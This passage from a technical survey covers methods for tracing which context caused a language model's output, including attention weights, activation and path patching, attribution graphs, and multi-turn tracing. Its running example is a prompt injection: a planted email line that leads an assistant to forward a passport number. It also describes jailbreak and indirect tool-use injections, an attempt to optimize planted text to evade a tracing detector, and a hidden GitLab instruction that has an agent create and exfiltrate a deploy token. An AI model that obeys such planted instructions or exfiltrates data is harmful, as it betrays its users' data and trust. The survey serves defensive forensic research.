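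The reason random subsets help is less obvious. If the scores in a head stay the same, leaving out some tokens multiplies all its remaining weights by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Much of the benefit may come from averaging over heads. With fewer planted lines present, a head that attends to such lines gives more weight to those that remain, while the weights in a head dominated by a sink barely change. The scores can also change because the text is different.

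Unlike AT2, AttnTrace never measures whether a segment changes the probability of the output. The evidence for it comes from tests with planted text, where it usually found the right passages, and deleting them stopped most of the attacks. Wang and colleagues also tried to evade it by optimizing a planted text to produce a chosen answer while drawing little attention in one layer. The text still drew at least three times as much attention as ordinary passages. This suggests that an injection can't easily work without drawing attention, though they tried only one type of optimization on one small model.

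### Attending to one name and writing another

Attention can also be high on tokens that have no influence. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) demonstrates this by editing activations instead of text. Ou asked a model to write a haiku about a quark and recorded its residual stream at the end of the prompt. Ou then subtracted the part that different prompts had in common and added the rest to the stream while the model processed a prompt that asked for a haiku about a cellphone and never mentioned quarks.

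Ou tested six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on eight pairs of topics. When Ou had the models quote their request, they named the inserted topic in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and topic pair. In the four models that reliably finished their poems, 95 of 96 haiku were about the inserted topic. In one model, the words for a given topic had an average probability of 0.84 when Ou inserted that topic and 0.05 when Ou inserted a different one.

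Ou then examined attention in two of the models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In this version, the true topic stood in unedited text, and Ou changed the activations only at a later instruction to quote the request. The smaller model attended to the true topic two to three times as strongly as in a normal run. Ou next blocked all attention to the true topic:

| Run | Attention blocked | What the models wrote about |
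|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | The true topic |
| Normal | To the true topic | Something else, every time |
| Normal | To random tokens, in the same total amount | The true topic, every time |
| Edited | None | The inserted topic |
| Edited | To the true topic | The inserted topic, every time |

The normal output depended on attention to the true topic, but the edited output did not, even though that attention was stronger in the edited run. Weight size was a poor guide to importance in normal runs too. Only 6 to 8% of the attention to the topic came from the last few positions of the prompt, yet blocking that part alone made the smaller model lose the topic 92% of the time, compared with only 25% for the larger model.

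A second experiment used the same name-completion task as the known GPT-2 circuit. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. Ou inserted activations from the same sentence with Alice in place of Mary. The heads still attended to Mary, at 100 to 120% of their normal strength, but they wrote Alice to the residual stream. Alice became the most likely next word in at least five of six cases in both Qwen-based models. In a Llama-based model, Alice overtook Mary but was less often the top word.

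As controls, Ou inserted either a random vector of the same size or activations from an unrelated task, and the heads wrote neither name. The result also held for heads that continue a repeated sequence. When Ou inserted activations from a different sequence, these heads' attention stayed at 110 to 112% of normal, but the model's prediction switched to the other sequence.

In the formula for a head's output, α stayed on Mary while f changed. Ou interprets this to mean that the heads worked normally, but the vectors they read no longer represented the words at those positions. An attention map would therefore have pointed to the wrong cause. AT2 and AttnTrace might have the same problem, because they rank segments of the context and the cause here wasn't in the context, but Ou didn't test them.

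This case shows that even a head with a well-understood function can attend to one thing and write another, so checking what it writes is a separate step. The case is extreme, since an attacker who can only plant text can't edit activations directly, and it doesn't show how often attention misleads in ordinary use.

### When the weights are unavailable

Attention weights are hard to obtain for long contexts. A context of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million pairs of tokens for each head, and fast implementations such as FlashAttention save memory by never storing the full table of weights. AT2 recalculates only the weights from the output's tokens to the context, which takes less than half the time of an ordinary run. AttnTrace processes subsets of the context instead of averaging over the whole context, which reduced memory use from 75 to 40 gigabytes for 30,000 tokens and a model with 8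 billion parameters. AttnTrace takes about 10 to 20 seconds for a typical output, or less if several processors handle the subsets in parallel.

Companies that offer closed models don't reveal the attention weights, so Wang and colleagues give the context and the closed model's output to a small open model and read its attention instead. This worked well in their tests on several commercial models. But as with AttriBoT's small proxy models, the tracing could miss an injection that works only on the original model.

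Some newer models have softmax attention weights in only some of their layers. Rizwan and colleagues note that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 use linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. Those layers have no softmax weights, so a method that relies on them would cover only the other 24 layers.

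## How does patching follow influence through the network?

Attention weights show where an attention head reads, but not whether the model uses what it copies. Activation patching can test this. The investigator runs the model on two versions of the context, copies part of its internal state from one run into the other, and measures how the output changes.

### Swapping one activation

The two versions should differ as little as possible. In the email example, one inbox contains the planted line about the passport, and the other has a neutral line with the same number of tokens in its place. With equal lengths, every later token has the same position in both inboxes, so each activation in one run has an obvious counterpart in the other. The investigator then takes these steps:

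1. Run the model on the inbox with the planted line and store its activations. This is the original run.
2. Run it on the inbox with the neutral line. This is the baseline run.
3. Repeat the baseline run, but replace the activation at one site with the stored one, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Calculate the normalized effect from the output scores of the three runs:

normalized effect = (patched − baseline) / (original − baseline)

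An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully reproduced the effect of the planted line. The output score is usually the difference between two answers' logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the probability of forwarding the passport number is 0.90 in the original run, 0.02 in the baseline run and 0.50 after the patch. In log-odds, these are 2.20, −3.89 and 0, so the normalized effect is 3.89/6.09 = 0.64. With plain probabilities, it would be 0.55.

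Patching also works in the other direction, by copying a neutral activation into the run with the planted line. The two directions can give different results because the redundancy problem also occurs inside the model. If two heads each carry the whole instruction, patching one head at a time in the first direction identifies both as causes, since either is sufficient, but the second direction identifies neither, since the unpatched head still carries the instruction.

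A site can be one neuron, one head's output, or the residual stream at one position and layer. In the residual stream, patching every token of the planted line before the first layer always gives 1, because this is the same as swapping the line. Patching the final position after the last layer also always gives 1, because the model calculates the next token from that vector alone. Only the sites in between show what route the information took.

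Building a matched pair also requires suspecting a particular email, because patching shows how the difference between the two inboxes reaches the output. An investigator who doesn't know which email mattered must either build a pair for each candidate or find the email by removal first.

### A misleading comment in a program

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, patched models that were processing code with misleading names or comments. They wrote 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the first, the names and comments matched the code. In the second, a small edit made a name or comment wrong, for instance by changing "even" to "odd". In the third, the edit changed the code instead. Every edit kept the number of tokens the same.

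Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters predicted what each function would return. Their accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on average when the words and the code disagreed, and many of the wrong answers matched what the misleading words implied. The researchers kept only functions that produced a conflict in at least one of the four models, so the drop isn't an estimate of how often such conflicts mislead models.

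They then patched the residual stream at each layer (28 or 32, depending on the model) and each token from the edit onward, in both directions.

| Site | Layer where patching had the most effect | Median of the largest normalized effect |
|---|---|---|
| The edited words or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between with an effect of at least 0.3 | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| Last token of the prompt | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

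The first and last rows had to be close to 1, for the reasons above, so the middle row is the informative one. In the median run, only one token between the edit and the end of the prompt had an effect of at least 0.3. In one example, the edit replaced "even" with "odd" in a function given to Qwen2.5-7B. The information first appeared at "odd", then at a 0 in the code that tests for evenness, and finally at the last token.

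An attribution method that highlighted the 0 would correctly identify where the model held the information but misidentify its source. When the models wrote unit tests instead, some of the information also passed through tokens they had just generated.

### Following one route

Patching a head's output measures its total effect, which includes its influence through every later component. Path patching isolates one route. The investigator chooses a sending head and one or more receivers, which can be later heads or the output itself, and then:

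1. Runs the model on both prompts and stores every head's output.
2. Repeats the first run with the sender's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads frozen at their stored values, and records what now arrives at the receivers.
3. Repeats the first run once more, changing only what the receivers read from the sender, and lets everything after them recompute.
4. Measures the change in the output.

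Patching a receiving head's queries, keys or values separately shows whether the sender changes where the head attends or what it copies.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. For the second prompt, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which kept the grammar but removed the clue provided by the repeated name.

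They started at the output and worked backward. Patching the route from each head directly to the output identified three heads that strongly favored "Mary". These heads attend to a name and copy it, so they were called Name Movers. Next, the researchers made the Name Movers' queries the receivers and found four more heads, the S-Inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports that the signal from these heads mainly reduces attention to the name in a certain position. Other heads first detect that "John" is repeated.

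The second "John" therefore largely determines the answer, although the model doesn't copy it. Its effect comes from turning attention away from the first "John". Someone who looked only at what the Name Movers copy would attribute the answer entirely to "Mary" and miss this influence.

The full circuit (the connected components that perform the task) failed the researchers' hardest tests of completeness. The researchers also didn't trace the MLP layers, even though the model can't do the task without them.

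In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) extended the method to any set of routes. They left the routes thought to matter unchanged, sent activations from a different text along all the others, and measured how much the output changed. They used this to test a common account of induction heads, which continue repeated text and also help models learn from examples. In this account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and an induction head uses the mark to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. In a two-layer model, the simplest version of this account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect. Adding more routes through the first layer raised this to 48.6%, which still left more than half unexplained.

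Attention knockout, a simpler method than path patching, cuts the link between two token positions by zeroing the attention weight from one to the other in chosen heads and layers. Ou used it to block attention to the true topic of a haiku. It doesn't require a second prompt, and it can show at which layers information leaves the planted line. However, it blocks everything that travels over the link, including grammar and other harmless information, while path patching replaces only what differs between the two prompts. A related technique in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) keeps every link but makes chosen heads attend equally to all tokens so far.

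### Replacing thousands of runs with a gradient

Patching each site separately takes one run per site. A prompt of 500 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 16,000 sites in the residual stream alone. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the gradient of the output score with respect to every activation:

estimated effect = gradient · (activation in the other run − activation in this run)

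This estimate assumes that the output would keep changing at its initial rate throughout the patch. Suppose one activation sets the log-odds of forwarding, and a patch raises them by 6.09, from −3.89 to 2.20. The probability of forwarding then rises from 0.02 to 0.90, a true effect of 0.88. At the starting point, however, the probability rises by only 0.0196 per unit of log-odds, so the estimate is 0.0196 × 6.09 = 0.12.

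Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature:

corrected effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the difference between the two activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Calculating this term takes one more backward pass and doesn't require computing all of H. In the example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.12 to 0.47. Splitting the patch into five equal steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one gives 0.90, close to the true 0.88.

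In this example, we could have avoided the problem by measuring log-odds instead of probability. That doesn't work in general, because attention and other operations after the patched site also make the response nonlinear. Zhang and Wang found that this downstream network caused most of the error. The curvature of the patched neuron was almost unrelated to the error, and correcting for only that curvature was worse than making no correction.

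The table shows some of the results for attention heads. The error is the average for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
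| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for name completion, though a single step can overshoot badly, as it does in Pythia. It barely helps with factual recall, where errors of around 50% remain. Those estimates are too inaccurate to trace how a planted falsehood competes with what a model learned in training.

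Comparing the curvature term with the original estimate gives a warning score for estimates that may be unreliable. In GPT-2, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the recommended threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

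Another option is to measure a few effects exactly. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that the errors in the estimates for a given prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components, shift all the other estimates by the sample's median error, and use the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using all the measurements on the components with the largest estimates. With many prompts for the same task, they could learn each component's usual error, which reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79%. An investigation of a single incident has only one prompt, so it would get the smaller reduction.

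### What patching one site can't show

Suppose that patching head B raises the output score by 0.5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one site at a time generally can't test whether B still adds 0.5 after an earlier head, A, has changed.

When the investigator patches only A, the network recomputes B, and when they patch only B, A keeps its normal value. The experiment therefore never tests most combinations of A and B, so two explanations can fit every measurement but predict different results for the untested combinations.

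Kadu and colleagues calculated how much single-site patching leaves unknown in an idealized case, where the connections between sites are straight lines and the output is a cubic polynomial. With two sites, the polynomial has 10 coefficients, and patching can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30.0% undetermined. With five sites, it can determine at most 16 of 56, which leaves 71.4% undetermined.

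Real models were less extreme. In 185 runs on three models, single-site patching could in principle distinguish every cubic explanation the researchers considered. But in 171 of the runs, an interaction they had predicted from the connection was more than ten times as visible (in mean square) when they patched both sites at once as when they patched only one.

The direct test needs four measurements:

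interaction = Y(A and B patched) − Y(A patched, B held) − Y(B patched) + Y(neither patched)

Y is the output score, and "held" means that B keeps its normal output instead of recomputing. This expression has the same form as the interaction between two planted lines. If it is zero, B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed.

In GPT-2, the interaction between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers was just 2.62% of a Name Mover's usual effect in a typical run, although it was much higher for some individual combinations. A preregistered repeat with 24 new prompts also found small interactions. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, so Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory. They also fixed what the Name Movers wrote, so their test excludes the S-Inhibition heads' most important effect, which is to change where the Name Movers attend. The result therefore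 suggests that the two outputs interact little when they combine, but it doesn't show how much the heads influence each other.

### Self-repair

Removing a head can understate its importance because other heads make up for the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three Name Movers from GPT-2 changes the margin between the correct name and the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

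*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers. This happened even though the model was trained without randomly disabling parts of the network, a practice that might have taught it to cope with losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that Pythia-1B also compensates for the loss of many later heads, but imperfectly.

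Gong and colleagues look for backups by removing each remaining head twice, once with the Name Movers present and once without them. Removing a backup has a much larger effect when the Name Movers are absent. Comparing the two effects separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where guessing would score 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. But the investigator must already know which primary heads to remove.

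*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that some components always push against a stronger one, in proportion to its signal, rather than switching on as backups when it fails. Suppose that a main head adds 3 to the correct answer and a counterweight subtracts a third of that, for a total of 2. Removing the main head also ends the subtraction, so the total falls by 2 rather than 3. It looks as if the counterweight repaired part of the damage, but on this account it only responded to a weaker signal in the usual way.

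To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge statements true or false. Instead of deleting the one or two neurons that mattered most, they adjusted the neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to its opposite. They then measured the contribution of later components:

contribution = own part + γ × signal

A negative γ indicates a counterweight. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted to three signal levels predicted the levels in between fairly well. A component that stayed off until the signal failed would have produced a bend.

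The evidence comes mostly from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected components that write words related to truth or falsity. *Copy Suppression* (2023) partly supports their account, attributing 39% of the repair after the loss of the Name Movers to two heads that normally oppose them. But it also describes backup heads that had little negative effect in the intact model and used a different mechanism. Counterweights probably explain much of self-repair, but perhaps not all.

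A language model compensates for a disabled component within a single run, while its weights stay fixed. People who lose some function after a stroke often regain part of it, but this takes weeks or months, as other parts of the brain adapt. A closer biological parallel is a second brain lesion that restores function lost to a first, because that recovery also depends on opposing influences that were already present.

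Self-repair is mainly a problem for claims about components. If an investigator deletes the planted line from the text and reruns the whole model, the result includes any compensation, so it correctly shows whether the assistant would have forwarded the number without the line.

### Graphs of learned features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. Attribution graphs therefore use a replacement model, which researchers train to imitate parts of the original model with units called features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable concept. The graph links input tokens to features and features to possible next tokens, with a strength for each link. Error nodes represent what the replacement model fails to reproduce.

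Security researchers at Zenity Labs applied this method to attacks in *Interpreting Jailbreaks and Prompt Injections with Attribution Graphs* (October 2025). A document instructed Qwen3-4B to begin with "OK" and describe what happened in Tiananmen Square. Features at the word "OK" in the document had strong links to "OK" as the first word of the answer. Doubling five of them made the model comply fully, while tripling a group of features related to regret made it refuse. Changing features and rerunning the model tests whether they cause the behavior, which the graph alone does not do.

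Their second study, Zenity Labs' *0-click indirect prompt injection with tool use*, examined a prompt of 486 tokens in Qwen3-1.7B. An instruction hidden in a tool result partly succeeded. The model called an Amazon tool but didn't send the email that the attacker wanted. Working backward from the output, the graph led to three positions:

- the last token of the prompt
- the word "email" in the injected text
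- the marker that opened an earlier, legitimate tool call

Changing some features at the last token made the model ask the user for confirmation instead. The results for the injected text were less clear. Multiplying its features by 4 lowered the probability of a tool call from 76.2% to 38.1%, and multiplying them by −3 lowered it to 45.7%. If the features simply promoted the attack, strengthening them should have raised the probability. Zenity Labs concluded that the model was mainly repeating the pattern of its earlier tool call, but recognized that this can't be the whole explanation, because all 544 prompts in the test set had the same structure and many of the attacks failed.

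In a later example with a different prompt format, an attack through a web browser tool succeeded until Zenity Labs added a "title" field to the tool's result. The graph then showed a strong feature that promotes "I" as the first word of a cautious reply. Reversing that feature made the model call the tool again. But most of the feature's activation came from error nodes, so Zenity Labs couldn't trace it back to the title. Their only evidence that the title mattered was the effect of adding it.

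The unexplained share can be large. Zenity Labs' *Appendix* gives two scores for graphs of three jailbreak and phishing prompts in Qwen3-1.7B. The replacement score, which is the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features, was 0.28 to 0.35, so error nodes interrupted about two-thirds of the influence. Completeness, which measures how well the graph explains the inputs to each node separately, was higher, at 0.79 to 0.84. Error nodes can easily interrupt a path with many steps even if each step is mostly explained.

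The graphs also keep the attention weights fixed at their values in the original run, so they can show what information moved from the injected text to a later token, but not why the heads attended to the injected text.

### The cost of long contexts

All of these demonstrations used contexts much shorter than a real agent's. GPT-2 completed single sentences, and the code experiment used short functions. Zenity Labs called their 486-token prompt "huge" and worried that replacement scores would fall as prompts grew longer and less like the replacement model's training text.

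A context of 100,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 3.2 million sites in the residual stream, so patching them one by one would take 3.2 million runs. If the context consists of 30 emails, patching all the tokens of an email together, one layer at a time, takes only 960 runs.

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs but needs a lot of memory. If each residual vector has 4,096 numbers and each number takes two bytes, storing the stream for 100,000 tokens takes about 26 gigabytes per inbox, not counting the other activations the backward pass needs. The estimates may also be less accurate, because replacing a whole planted line can change activations much more than replacing one token. Zhang and Wang designed their correction for single-token changes. Even with short prompts, it took 2.4 to 28.7 hours of processor time per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

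For a long inbox, it therefore makes sense to find the responsible email by removing emails, then patch only that email and the few later positions that its influence seems to pass through.

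## How is influence traced through the model's own words and actions?

An agent's own earlier text can come between a planted line and the harm it causes. In the email example, the planted line leads to the forwarding command mainly through the assistant's note that the passport number must be sent. A method that scores the command in one step, with all the earlier text held fixed, therefore gives most of the credit to the note. The note did cause the command, but the investigator still has to find out where the note came from.

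One way to find out is to score the causes of the note too, then combine the scores. The other is to change something and let the model reason again from that point. The first takes much less computation but relies on more assumptions.

### Adding up every route

Let W(i,j) be the direct influence of token j on a later token i. Tokens can't influence themselves or earlier tokens, so W is strictly lower-triangular, meaning that every entry on or above the diagonal is zero. For simplicity, treat the planted line, the note and the command as one token each, with invented influences:

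| | From the line | From the note | From the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the note | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| On the command | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

A one-step method gives the line 0.1 and the note 0.9. Multiplying W by itself gives the influence along routes that pass through one other token. Here there is only one such route, from the line through the note to the command, and its strength is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. W³ covers routes through two other tokens, of which there are none. The total is

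total influence = W + W² + W³ + …

so the line's total influence on the command is 0.1 + 0.72 = 0.82.

A route through n tokens has at most n − 1 steps, so the series ends. It equals (I − W)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix. This formula lets a computer add up all the routes without listing them, which is useful because even a 30-token text has about 268 million routes from the first token to the last.

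### From sentences to image patches

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply this sum to language models. Their graphs link readable tokens or sentences, unlike the feature graphs in the previous section. Their method, CAGE, takes the direct influences from any existing attribution method, sets negative ones to zero, and rescales the influences on each generated token so that they add up to 1. This is equivalent to a random walk that starts at the output and repeatedly moves back to an earlier token, with probability equal to that token's rescaled influence on the current one, until it reaches the prompt. A prompt token's score is the probability that the walk ends there.

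Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They compared it with five attribution methods used in the ordinary way, which counts only the prompt's direct influence on the output. One test used math word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted. The score was the fraction of relevant sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, with an average gain of 40%. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458.

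A second test measured how quickly the output became less probable as prompt sentences were removed in order of score. CAGE's order worked better in all 120 comparisons, which covered math problems, questions that require several steps, and lists of facts. The average gains were smaller here, at 11 to 16%, and some individual gains were negligible.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use a similar sum for models that reason about images. Their method, VTRACE, estimates direct influence from both the attention weights and the vectors that attention heads copy. In one example, a police officer's cap influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st when only the strongest route was followed, and 2nd when all the routes were added up. Much of its influence therefore came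 through many weak routes.

VTRACE was compared with seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning problems, mainly using a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. When the parts of the image and text that VTRACE ranked highest were restored first, the response's probability recovered faster, and the average score was 7.1% above the best baseline. When those parts were removed first, the score was 18.0% below the best baseline, and lower is better in this test. Leaving out the indirect routes reduced the restoration score from 0.610 to 0.470, a much larger loss than leaving out any other part of the method.

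However, these tests kept the whole response fixed, including its reasoning, so they measure the sum of the input's direct effects on each response token. They don't show whether the model would have reasoned to a different answer without the cap in its input.

### What can go wrong when scores are multiplied?

Errors compound along a route. In a ten-step route, underestimating every link by 10% makes the estimate for the route 65% too low, and overestimating every link by 10% makes it 2.6 times the true value.

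Small influences also accumulate. In a 100-token text where every token has a direct influence of 0.1 on every later one, adding up the direct and indirect influences gives the first token an influence of about 1,100 on the last. This number is useful only for ranking. CAGE prevents this growth by making the influences on each token add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz found that without this rule, one irrelevant sentence sometimes outweighed the relevant ones. In a test with 100 inputs, dropping the rule usually made the results worse, although it slightly improved one attention-based version.

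The rule has its own drawbacks. Suppose a word comes almost entirely from what the model learned in training, and two sentences in the prompt have influences on it of only 0.02 and 0.01. After rescaling, their shares are 0.67 and 0.33, as if they fully explained the word. Setting negative influences to zero also hides anything that makes the word less likely, such as an operator's warning never to obey requests in emails. Walker and Ewetz accept this because, when they kept negative influences, signs flipped repeatedly along a route and canceled out real contributions.

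Multiplication also assumes that any influence on a sentence carries over to everything that depends on that sentence. Suppose the assistant writes a note with one part about the passport number, which comes from the planted line, and another about lunch, which comes from Anna's email. The assistant then sends Anna a harmless reply. The reply depends on the note, and the note depends partly on the planted line, so a graph of whole sentences gives the planted line some credit for the reply. Splitting the text into smaller units reduces this problem but makes the graph larger and harder to read.

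### Backward through a conversation

For long conversations, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, avoid building one large matrix. They start from a phrase in the agent's output and apply an ordinary attribution method, which selects up to three earlier turns. What happens next depends on the kind of turn:

- At a user's message or the operator's instructions, the trace stops.
- At a tool result, it follows a fixed link to the agent's message that called the tool.
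- At one of the agent's own messages, the attribution method runs again, this time to explain that message from the turns before it.

The trace can go up to eight links back. At each turn, it keeps only the links whose scores are at least 85% of the highest.

In one conversation, an airline's agent told a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance would provide a full refund. A single attribution pass pointed to turn 27, a tool result that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traced the statement back to turn 24, where the agent had decided that the customer was eligible, and from there to the customer's health reason in turn 23 and the insurance record in turn 9. Tang and colleagues call the single pass's failure "provenance collapse". The agent's own message already included the information from the original sources, so the agent had little need to attend to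 them again.

The test covered 685 conversations in which agents used tools, with 3,970 phrases to explain. The table shows the average share of original sources found in the larger of the two collections, using four open models.

| Attribution method | Single pass | Single pass plus tool links | Tokengeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 15% | 16% | 87% |
| AT2 | 20% | 21% | 86% |
| AttnTrace | 28% | 32% | 65% |

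Nearly all of the gain came from repeating the attribution rather than from the fixed tool links. The share also rose from 24% to 78% with ContextCite, which removes text, so the gain didn't depend on using attention. Distance in turns wasn't the main problem for the single pass. Even among sources no more than four turns back, average attention found 59% of those one link away but only 21% of those two or three links away.

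Finding the right sources is easier than finding the routes by which they influence the model. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and false links, Tokengeist with average attention scored 53, compared with 19 for a single pass. Repeating the attribution also helped trace errors. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel, but the agent canceled the flight anyway. A useful trace leads to the outdated request the agent followed, rather than to the correction it ignored. For errors like this, the score for finding the source rose from 0.16 to 0.66 out of 1.

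Language models wrote the reference answers, but three of the researchers reviewed 100 early ones and found 95% acceptable. Their instructions were to leave out turns that only stated a general goal, so the test mostly measures where the agent got a fact or value, which is not always what made it act. Simply matching similar wording, when repeated in the same way, found 77% of the sources.

The stopping rule also matters when investigating attacks. In the email example, a trace could run back from the command to the note, the email with the planted line, the call that opened the inbox, and finally the user's request for a summary. The call and the request explain why the assistant read the email, but the malicious instruction entered with the email itself. An investigator therefore needs to check every tool result along the trace, not just where it ends.

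### Does the reader have to be the writer?

Tokengeist needs only a transcript, so it can use an open model to trace a conversation written by a closed one. In the larger collection, GPT-4.1 wrote the agent's messages. The attention weights therefore show how the open model reads those messages, which may differ from how GPT-4.1 produced them. Removal has the same limitation, because it measures how much less probable the text becomes for the open model.

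Tang and colleagues tested how much this matters by having two small open models rewrite the agent's messages and trace their own text. They scored a phrase only if the rewritten conversation preserved its whole route. Tokengeist still beat a single pass with every attribution method. In the smaller collection, Llama-3.1-8B with average attention scored 88 out of 100 for finding the right turns in its own text and 82 in the original versions of the same conversations. The two sets of phrases differed, and the routes in its own text were shorter, so the fact that the model was tracing its own text may explain only part of the difference.

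Attention weights can be recalculated accurately from a finished transcript if the same model wrote it. For 36 of Llama's messages, the researchers compared the weights during writing with those recalculated from the finished text. No weight differed by more than 0.07, and the ranking of earlier turns was identical. But when they left out the operator's instructions that Llama had seen while writing, the top three turns matched in at most 8% of cases. An accurate reconstruction therefore requires both the model that wrote the transcript and the complete original context, and an outsider investigating a commercial agent may have neither.

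### Letting the model reason again

Resampling avoids the need to multiply scores. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to difficult math problems by a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that it had to write a new one. They then compared the final answers:

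importance of S = D[answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they diverge. The researchers count only new sentences that differ in meaning from S, because a paraphrase would reveal little about whether S mattered. The model rewrites everything after the new sentence, so this measures the total effect of S.

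In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19 (the leading 6 needs only three bits). Resampling showed that sentence 13 sharply increased the chance of a correct answer. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, didn't detect this effect because the model hadn't done the calculation yet. Across the solutions, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps mattered more than calculations, which often follow almost automatically once the model has chosen a plan.

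Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects by blocking attention to one sentence while keeping the rest of the text fixed. The correlation between these estimates and the resampled effects on later sentences was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation is low partly because of noise and partly because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling measures total effects.

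Resampling takes a lot of compute, since continuing 100 times from every sentence of an average solution would require 14,400 runs, many of them thousands of tokens long. Resampling can also underestimate an idea's importance, because models often regenerate an idea after someone removes it. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore proposes measuring the effect when the idea is absent from the entire reasoning. It also counts how many times an investigator has to remove the idea before it stops reappearing.

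In the email example, if the investigator replaces the note but leaves the planted line, the assistant may write the note again. A low score would then be correct for that sentence but misleading about the idea of sending the number. If the idea keeps returning, its cause is probably earlier in the context. The note can also remain after the planted line is removed, which is why CausalArmor removes both.

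### Attacks spread over many actions

An agent's actions may change files or accounts, so rerunning it safely requires a simulated environment or recorded tool results. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026) instead build a causal graph from the record of the agent's actions in *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks*. In their example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for managing code. The issue page contains a hidden instruction to create a deploy token, which grants access to the code, and send it to an attacker. The agent opens the settings, finds the tokens page, creates the token, prepares a web request and sends it. Each action could be part of legitimate work, so a filter that checks actions one at a time can miss the attack.

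The graph has three kinds of links. One action may use data from another, pass on trust from one source to another, or make a later action possible. Mothukuri and Parizi use the graph to calculate whether the harm would still have occurred if the injection had been blocked. They then follow the links forward from the injection and backward from the harm to recover the chain of actions. This takes little computation by the language model, but the answer depends on the graph. If the graph lacks the link between the hidden instruction and the agent's decision to open the settings, the harm will appear unrelated to the injection.

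*AgentTracer* (2026) also works from logs. It looks for the point where the agent's actions depart from the user's intent, then reconstructs the attack from there. It located injections accurately in logs built from two existing collections of attacks on agents. But an agent can also depart from the user's intent by mistake, so an investigator should still rerun the agent without the suspected text if it is safe.

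## Which methods find a known cause, and at what cost?

Nobody knows the true cause of an ordinary output, so researchers can't check an attribution method against it. Instead, they either plant a cause and see whether the method finds it, or remove text from the context and see whether the method's scores predicted the effect on the output.

### How to check an attribution

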